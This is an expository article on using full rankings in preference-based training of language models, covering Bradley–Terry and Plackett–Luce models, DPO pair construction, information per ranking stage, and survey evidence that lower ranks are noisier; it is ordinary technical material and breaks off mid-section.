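# Full rankings in preference-based alignment: what they add and what noise they bring

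## Rankings, reward scores and the training of language models

Preference-based alignment is a family of methods for training language models on judgements about which of their answers are better. A developer takes a model that can already follow instructions, has it write several answers, or *responses*, to the same prompt, and collects judgements of them from people or other models. Training then makes the better responses more probable relative to the worse ones. A *ranking* orders the responses from best to worst. Some developers use the whole ranking, while others keep only the best response or a single pair, so it matters how much information the rest of the ranking holds and how reliable its lower part is.

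### Why the data are comparisons

Nobody knows how to write a formula for the quality of an answer to an arbitrary question, so Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats preference data as a stand-in for one. According to Lambert, this works because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, for both people and AI models. The winner of a comparison may still be wrong, since it only has to be better than the other responses shown.

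A developer could instead ask for a rating of each response on its own, say from 1 to 5, but people use the numbers differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, compared the two protocols. When annotators rated items one at a time, their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. When they compared items in pairs, their rankings agreed moderately better with the group consensus, with correlations of 0.777 to 0.923, against 0.714 to 0.870 for ratings. Annotators also differed in how they compared pairs, since some never declared a tie and at least one did so in a quarter of cases.

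Such verdicts originally came from people, but human data is expensive. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about half a million dollars, and says that many teams new to the field do without human data. They can instead use a *reward model*, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to stand in for human preference, or an *AI judge*, a general-purpose language model prompted to compare, rate or rank responses.

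Rankings save effort with all of these sources. Someone who ranks five responses settles ten comparisons at once, because $K$ responses contain $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. Judging the ten pairs separately would mean reading twenty texts instead of five, although ten comparisons from one ranking are not ten independent opinions. A reward model needs to produce only five scores, which can then be sorted. The saving matters most with human annotators. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) points out that generating extra responses is cheap compared with having people label them.

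### Value plus noise

Two people who read the same pair of responses often disagree, and the same person may answer differently on another day. The standard way to model this is *random utility*. Each option $i$ has a value $v_i$, chance adds a noise term $\varepsilon_i$, and the option with the largest sum wins:

$$u_i = v_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The Nobel Prize (2018) background paper on Daniel McFadden, an economics laureate of 2000, names Thurstone (1927) and Luce (1959) as early sources for models of this kind. It distinguishes two interpretations of the noise. In the psychological interpretation, choice is partly random. In McFadden's, choice is deterministic, and the noise represents what the analyst cannot observe about the person and the options. Both interpretations fit rankings of responses. A single annotator may answer inconsistently, and pooled answers from annotators with firm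 but different tastes will show much the same scatter.

If the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the probability of choosing $i$ from a set $S$ has a simple form, the logit formula:

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{\exp(\mu v_i)}{\sum_{j \in S} \exp(\mu v_j)}$$

The parameter $\mu$ is the *scale*. It is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, so a low scale means noisy choices. As $\mu$ grows without limit the most valuable option always wins, and at zero every option has the same chance. With only two options the formula becomes the *Bradley–Terry model*:

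$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(\mu (v_i - v_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose response A has value 4 and response B has value 3. At a scale of 1, A wins with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 73%. Doubling the scale raises this to 88%, and halving it lowers it to 62%, although neither response has become better or worse.

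Choices alone cannot be used to distinguish a low scale from small differences in value. *Derivation of the logit model*, a course note by Bierlaire at the Swiss university EPFL, shows that data identify only the product of the scale and the coefficients that make up the value. Analysts therefore usually set the scale to 1, so the estimated values include its effect. Applying this convention to a ranking assumes that the noise is as strong at the bottom of the list as at the top.

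### From comparisons to a trained model

The older way to improve a language model using comparisons is to train a reward model on them, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn high rewards. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied this method to summaries of Reddit posts. People picked the better of two summaries, and the reward model learned to predict the log odds of their choices.

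Write $r_\phi(x,y)$ for the score that a reward model with parameters $\phi$ gives to response $y$ for prompt $x$. In each training pair $y_w$ is the *chosen* response, the one the annotator preferred, and $y_l$ is the *rejected* one. The reward model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the scale set to 1 and the reward in the place of the value. The loss is small when the chosen response outscores the rejected one by a wide margin. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every response for a prompt changes nothing.

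The second step trains the language model, or *policy*, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The goal is the *KL-regularised objective*:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the model before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero when they are identical, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for departing from the reference model. Without this penalty, the policy could drift towards unusual responses for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

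Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The policy that maximises the objective has a known form: it multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

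The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very costly even to estimate. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The part that remains is the *implicit reward*,

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

and putting it where the reward model's score used to stand gives the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

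$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

A response has a positive implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference model. If $\beta = 0.5$ and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, their implicit rewards are about 0.35 and −0.35. The difference is 0.69, so the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's preference has risen from one half to two thirds.

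### Turning a ranking into training data

The DPO loss takes one pair of responses at a time, so it can't directly use a ranking of more than two. Suppose five responses to one prompt, A to E, have values of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a scorer ranks them in that order. A developer can either split the ranking into pairs, using some rule of *pair construction*, or change the loss to accept more than two responses.

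| Construction | What enters training from A > B > C > D > E |
|---|---|
| All pairs | Ten pairs, from A over B to D over E |
| Highest against lowest | One pair, A over E |
| Best against the rest | A over each of B, C, D and E, or a single choice of A out of five |
| Loss on the whole list | A out of five, B out of the remaining four, C out of three, D over E |

Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, cite OpenAI's InstructGPT as an example of training on all pairs. They write that many academic studies instead score several responses with a reward model and keep only the highest and the lowest. Some pairs are more reliable than others. At a scale of 1, a single comparison would put A above E 98% of the time but D above E only 73%. Using all pairs therefore includes many uncertain comparisons, while using only the extremes gives one fairly certain comparison and leaves B, C and D unused.

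"Best against the rest" covers several practices. Lambert describes one from the UltraFeedback dataset and its derivatives, which pair the highest-rated response with a lower-rated one picked at random. Another uses all four pairs that contain A. Tang and Feng derive a version without pairs, which applies the logit formula to the choice of one response out of the whole set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{best}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\hat r_\theta(x,A)\big)}{\sum_{y \in \{A,B,C,D,E\}} \exp\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big)}$$

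With the values above, A has a 64% chance of being chosen as the best of the five responses. This loss does not use the order among B, C, D and E, so the annotator only needs to identify the best response.

A loss on the whole list repeats the same step. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, or *stages*: A is chosen from five responses, then B from the remaining four, and so on. The last stage, D over E, is an ordinary DPO pair. A *top-k ranking* stops after $k$ stages and leaves the remaining responses unordered at the bottom. Rafailov and colleagues had already noted that their derivation extends to full rankings through the Plackett–Luce model, the counterpart of Bradley–Terry for ordered lists. Tang and Feng argue for losses that cover more stages because cutting a ranking into pairs can distort the preferences behind it and discard useful information, but their argument is weaker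 if the later stages are mostly noise.

### What developers do now

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of one current method for building preference pairs, used for two Japanese models with about 8 and 32 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, each model wrote four responses to every prompt. An AI judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored most of them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring response was labelled chosen and the lowest-scoring rejected. Where scores tied, a random draw picked one response from the top group and up to two from the bottom group.

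The team then kept a helpfulness pair only if the best score was above 6 and the gap between best and worst was at least 2. For safety prompts, which the judge scored from 1 to 5, the best score had to be above 3 and the gap at least 1. The team also dropped every pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The final sets held 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger, and the team ran DPO on them with $\beta = 0.5$.

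Except when there are ties, this recipe discards the two middle responses and always uses the bottom-ranked one as the rejected response. If the judge swaps the third and fourth responses, the model learns to avoid a different response, but the chosen response is probably still better than the rejected one. The same mistake does more damage when training uses all pairs, because the third and fourth responses then form their own training example, which would be mislabeled.

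The length rule guards against another kind of error. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) argues that the two responses should differ as much as possible in quality and as little as possible in irrelevant features. Its own filter removes pairs that differ by more than 100 words. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also drew four candidates per prompt and paired high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones, using Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, but their composite score favoured length and they required the chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one. DPO on these pairs raised the smaller model's benchmark average from 48.99 to 59.18 but damaged instruction following. The benchmark instructions were to reply with only the letter of the answer, and the share of replies that did so fell from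 70% before DPO to 10% after it. Cheng and colleagues attribute the fall to their selection rule, which rewarded length and gave no credit for following instructions.

Recipes also differ in the scorer. For writing prompts, *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes pairs built from the scores of an in-house reward model, while people constructed and annotated the pairs for instruction-following constraints. A minimum score gap removes close calls only to the extent that the scores are accurate, and a scorer may well be less accurate among poor responses than among good ones. The value of a full ranking therefore depends on whether the lower ranks are less reliable than the upper ones, so that the scale falls from the choice of A out of five to the choice of D over E, and on whether such a fall changes what the model learns.

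## How much information a full ranking holds

### A ranking as a series of choices

The *Plackett–Luce model* gives the probability of a whole ranking by applying the logit formula once per stage. Number the responses by rank, so that $y_1$ is the best and $y_K$ the worst, and write $v_1$ to $v_K$ for their values. With the scale set to 1,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{s=1}^{K-1} \frac{\exp(v_s)}{\sum_{j=s}^{K} \exp(v_j)}$$

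Each factor is the probability of choosing the response at rank $s$ from those left at that stage. In the running example of responses A to E, the four stages have probabilities of 0.64, 0.64, 0.67 and 0.73. Their product is about 0.20, so an annotator who follows the model puts all five responses in the correct order about one time in five.

Researchers in several fields found the formula independently. Allison and Christakis (1994), in *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*, name Luce (1959) and Plackett (1975) among its precedents and credit Beggs, Cardell and Hausman (1981) with proposing it in economics, where it became known as the rank-ordered logit. Marketing researchers called it the exploded logit because it splits, or "explodes", one ranking into several choices.

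Multiplying the stage probabilities together requires a strong assumption. In the random utility model, a person forms one noisy impression of each response and sorts the responses by it. The same noise therefore applies at both stages, and ranking A first already gives evidence about that noise because it rules out very high noise terms for B, C, D and E. The product formula is correct only if this evidence leaves the odds among the remaining responses unchanged. *Independence from irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), also called Luce's choice axiom, supplies that condition. Under IIA, the odds of B against C are the same whichever other responses are on offer and whichever the annotator has already picked. Albagli (2026), in *Estimating Preferences from Coarse Rankings*, explains that Beggs, Cardell and Hausman used this property to derive the likelihood of a ranking.

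If the noise terms are independent and share one distribution, rankings break up into separate choices only when that distribution is the Gumbel, according to a theorem that Bergland (1993) reviews in *Estimation of Stated Preferences from Incomplete Rankings*. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, calculate the probability of every ranking of three options under uniform noise. If we call the options A, B and C, their figures imply that B beats C in 72% of all rankings, but in only 69% of those that put A first. Under Gumbel noise the two percentages would be equal.

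IIA can also fail when two responses are near-copies. An annotator who dislikes one will probably dislike the other, so their noise terms are not independent. Allison and Christakis accept the model as an approximation. They argue that IIA is no less plausible for rankings than for single choices, and that rankings make violations easier to detect. They also stress that the formula does not require anyone to rank from the top down, because the stages are only one way to interpret it.

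For a top-k ranking, the product stops after the first k stages. Yan and Yoo point out that when the model is right, leaving out the lower stages makes the estimates less precise but introduces no bias in large samples. Allison and Christakis treat two tied responses as having an order the analyst cannot see, and add the probabilities of both possible orders.

### What each stage adds

*Fisher information* measures how precisely an observation pins down unknown values. Doubling it has the same effect as doubling the sample, and the variance of a good estimate is roughly its inverse. For a single choice, differentiating the log of the logit formula with respect to $v_i$ gives 1 minus $p_i$ if response $i$ wins and minus $p_i$ if it loses, where $p_i$ is its probability of winning. The variance of that derivative is $p_i(1-p_i)$. Summing over the responses gives the total information in the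 choice (the trace of the information matrix):

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

If $m$ responses have equal value, each wins with probability $1/m$, and the total information in the choice is $1 - 1/m$. A ranking of four responses consists of three choices, from four, three and then two responses, which contribute 0.75, 0.67 and 0.50. The full ranking therefore holds 1.92, which is 156% more than the best choice alone. One comparison between two responses holds 0.50, so the ranking is worth about 3.8 independent comparisons spread evenly over the responses, although it contains six pairs.

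For any $K$, the stages add up to $K - (1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1K)$. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014) derives the same quantity, divided by $K$, as part of a lower bound on estimation error.

| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Information in the best choice | Information in the full ranking | Equivalent independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
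| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.75 | 1.92 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.80 | 2.72 | 5.4 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.89 | 6.17 | 12.3 |

Choosing only the best response gives at most 1 unit of information, twice as much as a single comparison, however many responses the annotator reads. The information in a full ranking keeps growing with the length of the list. Per response read, a pair yields 0.25, a ranking of four 0.48 and a ranking of nine 0.69, and the limit for very long lists is 1. Hajek and colleagues tested this pattern in a simulation with 1,024 items. They split full rankings into separate groups of equal size, keeping the total number of items ranked the same, and estimated the values from the order within each group. Using pairs instead of the full list raised the squared error about fourfold when all items had equal value, as the formula predicts, and about sixfold when the values ranged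 from −2 to 2.

A choice holds the most information when the responses have equal values. When responses clearly differ, the outcome is easier to predict and so holds less information. In the running example, the choice of A out of five responses holds 0.53, compared with 0.80 for five equal responses.

Full rankings also give more precise estimates when the items' values are close but not equal. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, simulated rankings of three to six items drawn from a pool of 1,000 items with values between −0.5 and 0.5. The standard deviation of the estimates was 0.187 using only the best choice, 0.135 using the top two and 0.105 using the full ranking. Squaring the ratio of 0.187 to 0.105 shows that best choices alone would need about 3.2 times as many lists to match the precision of full rankings. The equal-value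 formula gives 3.1 for the same mix of list lengths.

### Why six pairs are worth fewer than six comparisons

Pairs from one ranking carry overlapping information. If A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C, so the third pair adds no information. Pairs that contain A also share the noise in the annotator's impression of A, so one misreading can make several of them wrong. The overlap grows with the length of the list, and a pair is worth 0.64 of an independent comparison in a ranking of four but 0.34 in a ranking of nine.

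One way to avoid the dependence is to use only pairs that share no response. Hajek and colleagues note that such pairs are independent under the Plackett–Luce model if the analyst selects them without looking at the ranking. Four responses then give two comparisons, A against B and C against D, with a total information of 1.0. This is more than the best choice holds but only slightly more than half of what the full ranking holds.

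Developers who train on all pairs ignore the dependence between pairs from the same ranking. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves error bounds for both this approach and the full Plackett–Luce likelihood. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from rankings, argues that splitting a ranking into pairs keeps the data but loses its joint structure.

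That loss is small. Multiplying the six Bradley–Terry probabilities as though they were independent gives the wrong probability for the ranking, but Han and Xu prove that the resulting estimates still approach the true values as the data grow. This is because any two responses in a Plackett–Luce ranking, taken alone, follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same values. Fitting all pairs means finding the values at which each response's expected rank equals its average observed rank. For four responses of equal value, Han and Xu's variance formula implies an information of 1.80, compared with 1.92 for the full likelihood. In their simulation, the standard deviation was 0.112 when fitting all pairs and 0.105 with the full likelihood, a gap that about 14% more data would close.

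Ignoring the dependence does more harm to error bars. Software that treats the six pairs as independent observations calculates an information of 3.0 when the fit actually has 1.8, so its standard errors are about 23% too small.

### How InstructGPT used its rankings

OpenAI's team had a related problem when it trained the reward model for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. The team first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass. In a ranking of $K$ responses, each response appeared in $K-1$ pairs and so could enter up to eight separate updates, and this model tended to overfit when trained on the same data twice.

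The team solved this by keeping all pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses. The reward model then scored each response once instead of once per pair, which saved computation, and it no longer overfitted. A batch of 64 prompts could contain up to 2,304 comparisons. The labelling interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, but the team dropped tied pairs from training.

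Overfitting and statistical dependence are separate problems, although both arise because a response appears in several pairs. Grouping the pairs prevents repeated updates on the same response, but the pairs remain as dependent as before.

Averaging also affects how much each prompt counts. Lambert explains that without it, prompts with more responses would dominate the loss, since a list of nine has six times as many pairs as a list of four. Averaging gives both lists equal weight, even though the longer one holds about 3.2 times as much information if the responses are of equal value. Hajek and colleagues instead weight each pair by $1/(K-1)$, which gives the list of nine 2.25 times the total weight of the list of four. Averaging over all pairs therefore seems to undervalue long rankings, at least if their lower stages are as reliable as their upper ones.

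### When the lower stages are noisier

So far every stage has had the same scale. To let reliability change down the list, give each stage its own scale $\mu_s$:

$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{s=1}^{K-1} \frac{\exp(\mu_s v_s)}{\sum_{j=s}^{K} \exp(\mu_s v_j)}$$

A falling $\mu_s$ represents an annotator who picks the best response carefully and orders the rest more casually. This formula describes different behaviour from the original. Yan and Yoo discuss a more general version, with separate coefficients at every stage, and point out that no single set of noisy impressions can produce it, so the annotator has to make a new choice, with new noise, at each stage.

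Suppose that the scales for four responses are 1, 0.7 and 0.5. These are illustrative numbers, though surveys have estimated such scales from human rankings. The scale multiplies the derivative used above, so it multiplies the information by its square. For responses of equal value:

| Stage | Information at a constant scale | Scale | Information at the falling scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
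| Best of the remaining three | 0.67 | 0.7 | 0.33 |
| Better of the last two | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Full ranking | 1.92 | | 1.20 |

If the analyst knows the scales, the gain over the best choice falls from 156% to 60%. The gain can't become negative, because a square is never below zero. Even a very noisy stage adds a little, unless it is pure noise. An analyst who has to estimate the scales from the same rankings will generally lose part of the gain.

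The trouble starts when the analyst pools all stages as if they had the same scale. Each stage then pulls the estimate towards its own scale times the true values. When the values are close together, the result is an average of the scales, weighted by the constant-scale information in the second column of the table:

$$\frac{0.75 \times 1 + 0.67 \times 0.7 + 0.50 \times 0.5}{1.92} \approx 0.77$$

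The pooled estimates are about 23% too small, and collecting more rankings does not correct them. Estimates shrink as lower ranks are added, an effect called *attenuation*. The ratio of the estimate to the true value is 1 with the best choice alone, 0.86 with the second stage added, and 0.77 with the third.

How much the shrinkage matters depends on how the values are used. If all values shrink by the same factor, their order and relative sizes stay the same. In the KL-regularised objective, multiplying every reward by 0.77 has the same effect as making $\beta$ about 1.3 times as large. A developer who tunes $\beta$ would partly undo this without noticing. After correction for the shrinkage, the pooled fit has an information of 1.12, still 50% more than the best choice alone. A developer who cares only about relative values therefore does better by pooling all three stages than by discarding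 the last two.

This has a limit, because pooling weights a noisy stage the same as a reliable one. If the first two stages have scales of 1 and 0.7, adding the third to a pooled fit improves the estimated relative values only if its scale is above about 0.4. Below that, dropping the third stage is better than pooling it, and modelling its scale would be better still.

When the values are further apart, the shrinkage is also uneven. If A is much better than the rest, it is nearly always chosen at the first stage, so the data comparing B with C come mostly from later, noisier stages. The gap between B and C then shrinks more than the gap between A and B, which distorts the relative values as well.

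### Ranking from the worst up

An annotator could also build a ranking from the bottom, by removing the worst response, then the worst of those left, and so on. One might expect the same probabilities, but the Plackett–Luce model gives different ones. Take three responses with weights $\exp(v)$ of 4, 3 and 1. From the best down, the order A, B, C has probability

$$\frac{4}{4+3+1} \times \frac{3}{3+1} = 0.375$$

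From the worst up, the chance of being picked as worst should be high for poor responses, so the weights become their reciprocals, 1/4, 1/3 and 1. These leave every two-way comparison unchanged: A still beats B with probability 4/7. The same order now requires C to be picked as worst of three and then B as worse than A:

$$\frac{1}{\tfrac14+\tfrac13+1} \times \frac{\tfrac13}{\tfrac14+\tfrac13} = \frac{12}{19} \times \frac{4}{7} \approx 0.361$$

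Bergland calls this the reversibility paradox and traces it to Block and Marschak (1960), who showed that for three options the two directions agree only if the person is indifferent among all three. The paradox arises because the Gumbel distribution is asymmetric. Allison and Christakis note that models with symmetric noise, such as the normal distribution, avoid the problem but are harder to compute and usually give very similar results. The documentation for Stata's *cmrologit*, which fits the model, warns that reversing the order changes more than the signs of the coefficients.

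The difference is small in this example, but the direction of ranking matters more when annotators become less reliable at each stage. An annotator who tires while ranking from best to worst makes the least careful choice between the two worst responses. If the annotator ranks from worst to best, that choice is between the two best responses, and a top-k ranking would keep the least reliable part of the list.

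Fitting all pairs avoids the reversibility problem. Ranking from the top or from the bottom implies the same Bradley–Terry probability for every pair, so the estimates approach the same values either way, as long as the scale is constant. However, when four responses of equal value are ranked from the top, the all-pairs fit loses 6% of the information.

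## Surveys that tested how reliably people rank

Since at least the early 1980s, economists and marketing researchers have asked whether people order the bottom of a list as reliably as the top. In their surveys people rank options such as bus services, telephones or fruit, which usually differ in a few attributes. The analyst writes the value of option $i$ as a weighted sum of its attributes:

$$v_i = \beta_1 x_{i1} + \beta_2 x_{i2} + \dots$$

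For a bus service, $x_{i1}$ might be the fare and $x_{i2}$ the travel time. Each *coefficient* $\beta$ measures how much weight people give to one attribute.

If people rank the whole list with the same values and the same noise, the coefficients estimated from first choices should match those from second or third choices, apart from sampling error. If later choices reflect the same values but are noisier, every coefficient shrinks by the same factor. If people judge poor options by different criteria from good ones, the coefficients also change relative to one another. Researchers can use ranking surveys to distinguish these three outcomes, but the surveys are much weaker evidence of what causes them.

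### Testing whether ranks can be pooled

The marketing researchers Chapman and Staelin described the basic trade-off in 1982. Each extra rank adds observations, which reduces sampling error, but lower ranks are more likely to be random. They proposed testing whether the coefficients are equal at different ranks and pooling only the first few ranks, stopping where the test rejects equality.

A common version of this test compares log-likelihoods, which measure how well a model fits. The analyst fits the first choices and the second choices separately, giving $L_1$ and $L_2$, then fits both together with one set of coefficients, giving $L_{12}$. The test statistic is

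$$LR = 2\,(L_1 + L_2 - L_{12})$$

Separate coefficients always fit at least as well as shared ones. If the true coefficients are the same at both ranks, the improvement is due to chance and $LR$ follows a chi-square distribution. A value much larger than expected from this distribution means the ranks should not be pooled.

Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, studied rankings of eight telephone options and found that the coefficients shrank as they included more ranks. Their specification test checked whether estimates from different parts of the ranking differed by more than sampling error could explain. They then gave each rank its own scale and suggested relying on the top few ranks, which people seemed to order more carefully. They offered no general rule for how many ranks to keep, because the number depended on the products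 and the list's length.

Short lists can have the same problem. In the early 1990s Ben-Akiva, Morikawa and Shiroishi analysed rankings of only four alternatives and found that the answers became less stable at lower ranks and that simple pooling biased the estimates.

### A scale for every rank

Bradley and Daly (1992), in *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, estimated how far the scale falls at each step. Their data came from home interviews with about 300 bus commuters in Stockholm. In three experiments, on service levels, bus stops and vehicles, each person ranked nine cards describing possible bus services. The interviewers laid a card with the best possible features at one end of a metre stick and a card with the worst at the other, and the commuters arranged the nine cards in between.

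Bradley and Daly treated each ranking as eight successive choices and estimated the scale of each choice relative to the first:

| Rank chosen | Options left | Service levels | Bus stops | Vehicles | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
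| 6 | 4 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

All the scales below the first rank are significantly smaller than 1. A scale of 0.22 means that the noise is about four and a half times as strong as in the first choice. If two options differ in value by 2, people choose the better one 88% of the time at a scale of 1, but only 61% at 0.22.

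The lower ranks still hold some information. For nine options of equal value, the mean scales in the table imply that a full ranking holds about 2.0 units of information, compared with 0.9 for the best choice alone and 6.2 for a full ranking if the scale were constant. The first four choices supply 87% of that 2.0. This fits Bradley and Daly's advice to use only the first three or four ranks, check how the results change as ranks are added, and estimate separate scales.

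Ignoring the scales also distorted the relative sizes of the coefficients. In the pooled model of service levels, having to change buses mattered about as much as a 20% change in travel time (coefficients of −0.56 and 0.53). Once each rank had its own scale, changing buses mattered more than twice as much as the change in travel time (−1.52 and 0.66). In the pooled model of the vehicle experiment, cleaning a bus inside and out was worth almost no more than cleaning only the inside (0.39 and 0.37). With separate scales, the coefficients were 2.92 and 1.65.

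The commuters seem to have weighed the attributes differently at different ranks, as well as ranking with different amounts of noise. Adding seven scales to let the noise vary by rank improved the log-likelihood by 88, 69 and 117 units in the three experiments. Estimating a full set of coefficients for each rank improved it by a further 175, 108 and 180 units, which is significant even allowing for the 30 to 42 extra parameters.

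To check that their method did not create the pattern, Bradley and Daly simulated rankings with equally strong Gumbel noise at every rank. None of the resulting scales differed significantly from 1. The check does not cover noise with a different distribution.

### Fatigue in repeated comparisons

People also become less consistent over a series of separate comparisons. Bradley and Daly also analysed 234 interviews about train services in the Netherlands, in which each person made about 13 choices between two options. Relative to the second choice, the scale was 0.96 at the fourth, 0.63 at the tenth and 0.37 at the twelfth. They recommend asking for no more than about ten comparisons.

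However, the relative sizes of the coefficients hardly changed. Travellers valued an hour of travel time at 11.60 guilders when the model did not account for fatigue and at 11.56 when it gave each choice its own scale. Estimating separate coefficients for each choice did not significantly improve the fit either. Fatigue in this survey thus added noise without changing people's priorities, whereas in the bus rankings both the noise and the priorities changed.

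The comparison is not quite fair to rankings. An interview program presented the pairs in random order, so good and bad options were equally likely to appear late. In a ranking, the respondent's preferences determine which options are left at the end, and these are mostly poor ones. Bradley and Daly point out that this makes it hard to separate the effect of a low rank from the effect of the options that receive it.

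### Rankings that stayed fairly reliable

Not every survey found a steep fall. Allison and Christakis asked 475 physicians to rank eight life-sustaining treatments by how likely they were to withdraw them, and 413 gave usable rankings. The coefficients for the first four ranks differed from those for the rest (chi-square = 74.3, 7 degrees of freedom, p < 0.0001).

Extra noise would have pulled all the later values towards zero, but the standard deviation of the eight values fell by only 5%, from 0.810 in the early ranks to 0.767 in the later ones. Allison and Christakis considered this drop too small to support any conclusion about carelessness. They measured the other treatments against antibiotics, so if respondents valued antibiotics more at the later stages, that could explain the pattern. They saw little danger in using the full rankings and warned that treating the later ranks as ties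 could waste a lot of information.

It may have helped that physicians probably knew all eight treatments well and could give equal ranks to treatments they saw as equivalent. Nearly half of them (203 of 413) used ties. A survey that forbids ties will collect some arbitrary orderings, because respondents have to invent an order where they have no preference.

Asking people for a full ranking also does not seem to make their first choice less reliable. Scarpa and colleagues, whose own survey appears below, cite a 2008 study by Caparrós, Oviedo and Campos that compared rankings with questions asking only for the best option. First ranks and simple choices gave consistent estimates of people's preferences when the survey design was the same and the analysis allowed for differences in scale.

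### Options that people do not want

People may have clear preferences among the options they would accept but not among the rest. In an experiment to test this, 202 American adults ranked seven fruit products (three varieties of pomegranate, two packs of ready-to-eat pomegranate seeds, pomegranate juice and a pineapple) and an eighth option, buying nothing. Everyone ranked the products four times: at the start, after each of two sets of health information, and after tasting them.

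Some participants had to buy one of the ranked products at its market price. A random draw selected the product, with better odds for products ranked higher. This gave people a reason to rank honestly, although a mistake near the bottom was likely to affect them less than one near the top.

The researcher fitted models to the whole list and to only the products that each person ranked above buying nothing. The model fitted to just the top choice from the restricted list predicted best, identifying the chosen product 61.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the model fitted to the top choice from the whole list. On a second measure, the average predicted probability of the chosen products minus that of the others, the two models scored 0.309 and 0.297. Adding lower ranks reduced accuracy, though models fitted to the full ranking did better than those fitted to only the first four or five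 places.

In the same experiment, using each person's best and second-best products gave better predictions than using the best and the worst, for which the second measure was only 0.137. Pooling the two choices failed in both cases. The chi-square for a difference in coefficients was 79.8 between the best and second-best choices and 221.8 between the best and the worst.

Noise explains little of this result. The coefficients differed significantly between products above and below the no-purchase option, but the scale did not, except in the full ranking. People apparently used different criteria to judge the products they would not buy.

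The study concluded that only the best choice was usable in these data. The prediction scores alone can't support so strong a conclusion, because each model appears to have been scored on the choices it was fitted to. If so, a model that includes the lower ranks also has to predict the order of products people care little about, which is harder than predicting their favourite. The failed pooling tests are better evidence for the conclusion.

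### Best–worst questions

Some surveys ask people to pick the best option, then the worst, then the best and worst of those left, and so on until the ranking is complete. Advocates of this *best–worst* method argue that people find extremes easier to identify than the middle. If so, an ordinary ranking should be least reliable in the middle, but if people instead pay less attention as they move down the list, it should be least reliable at the bottom.

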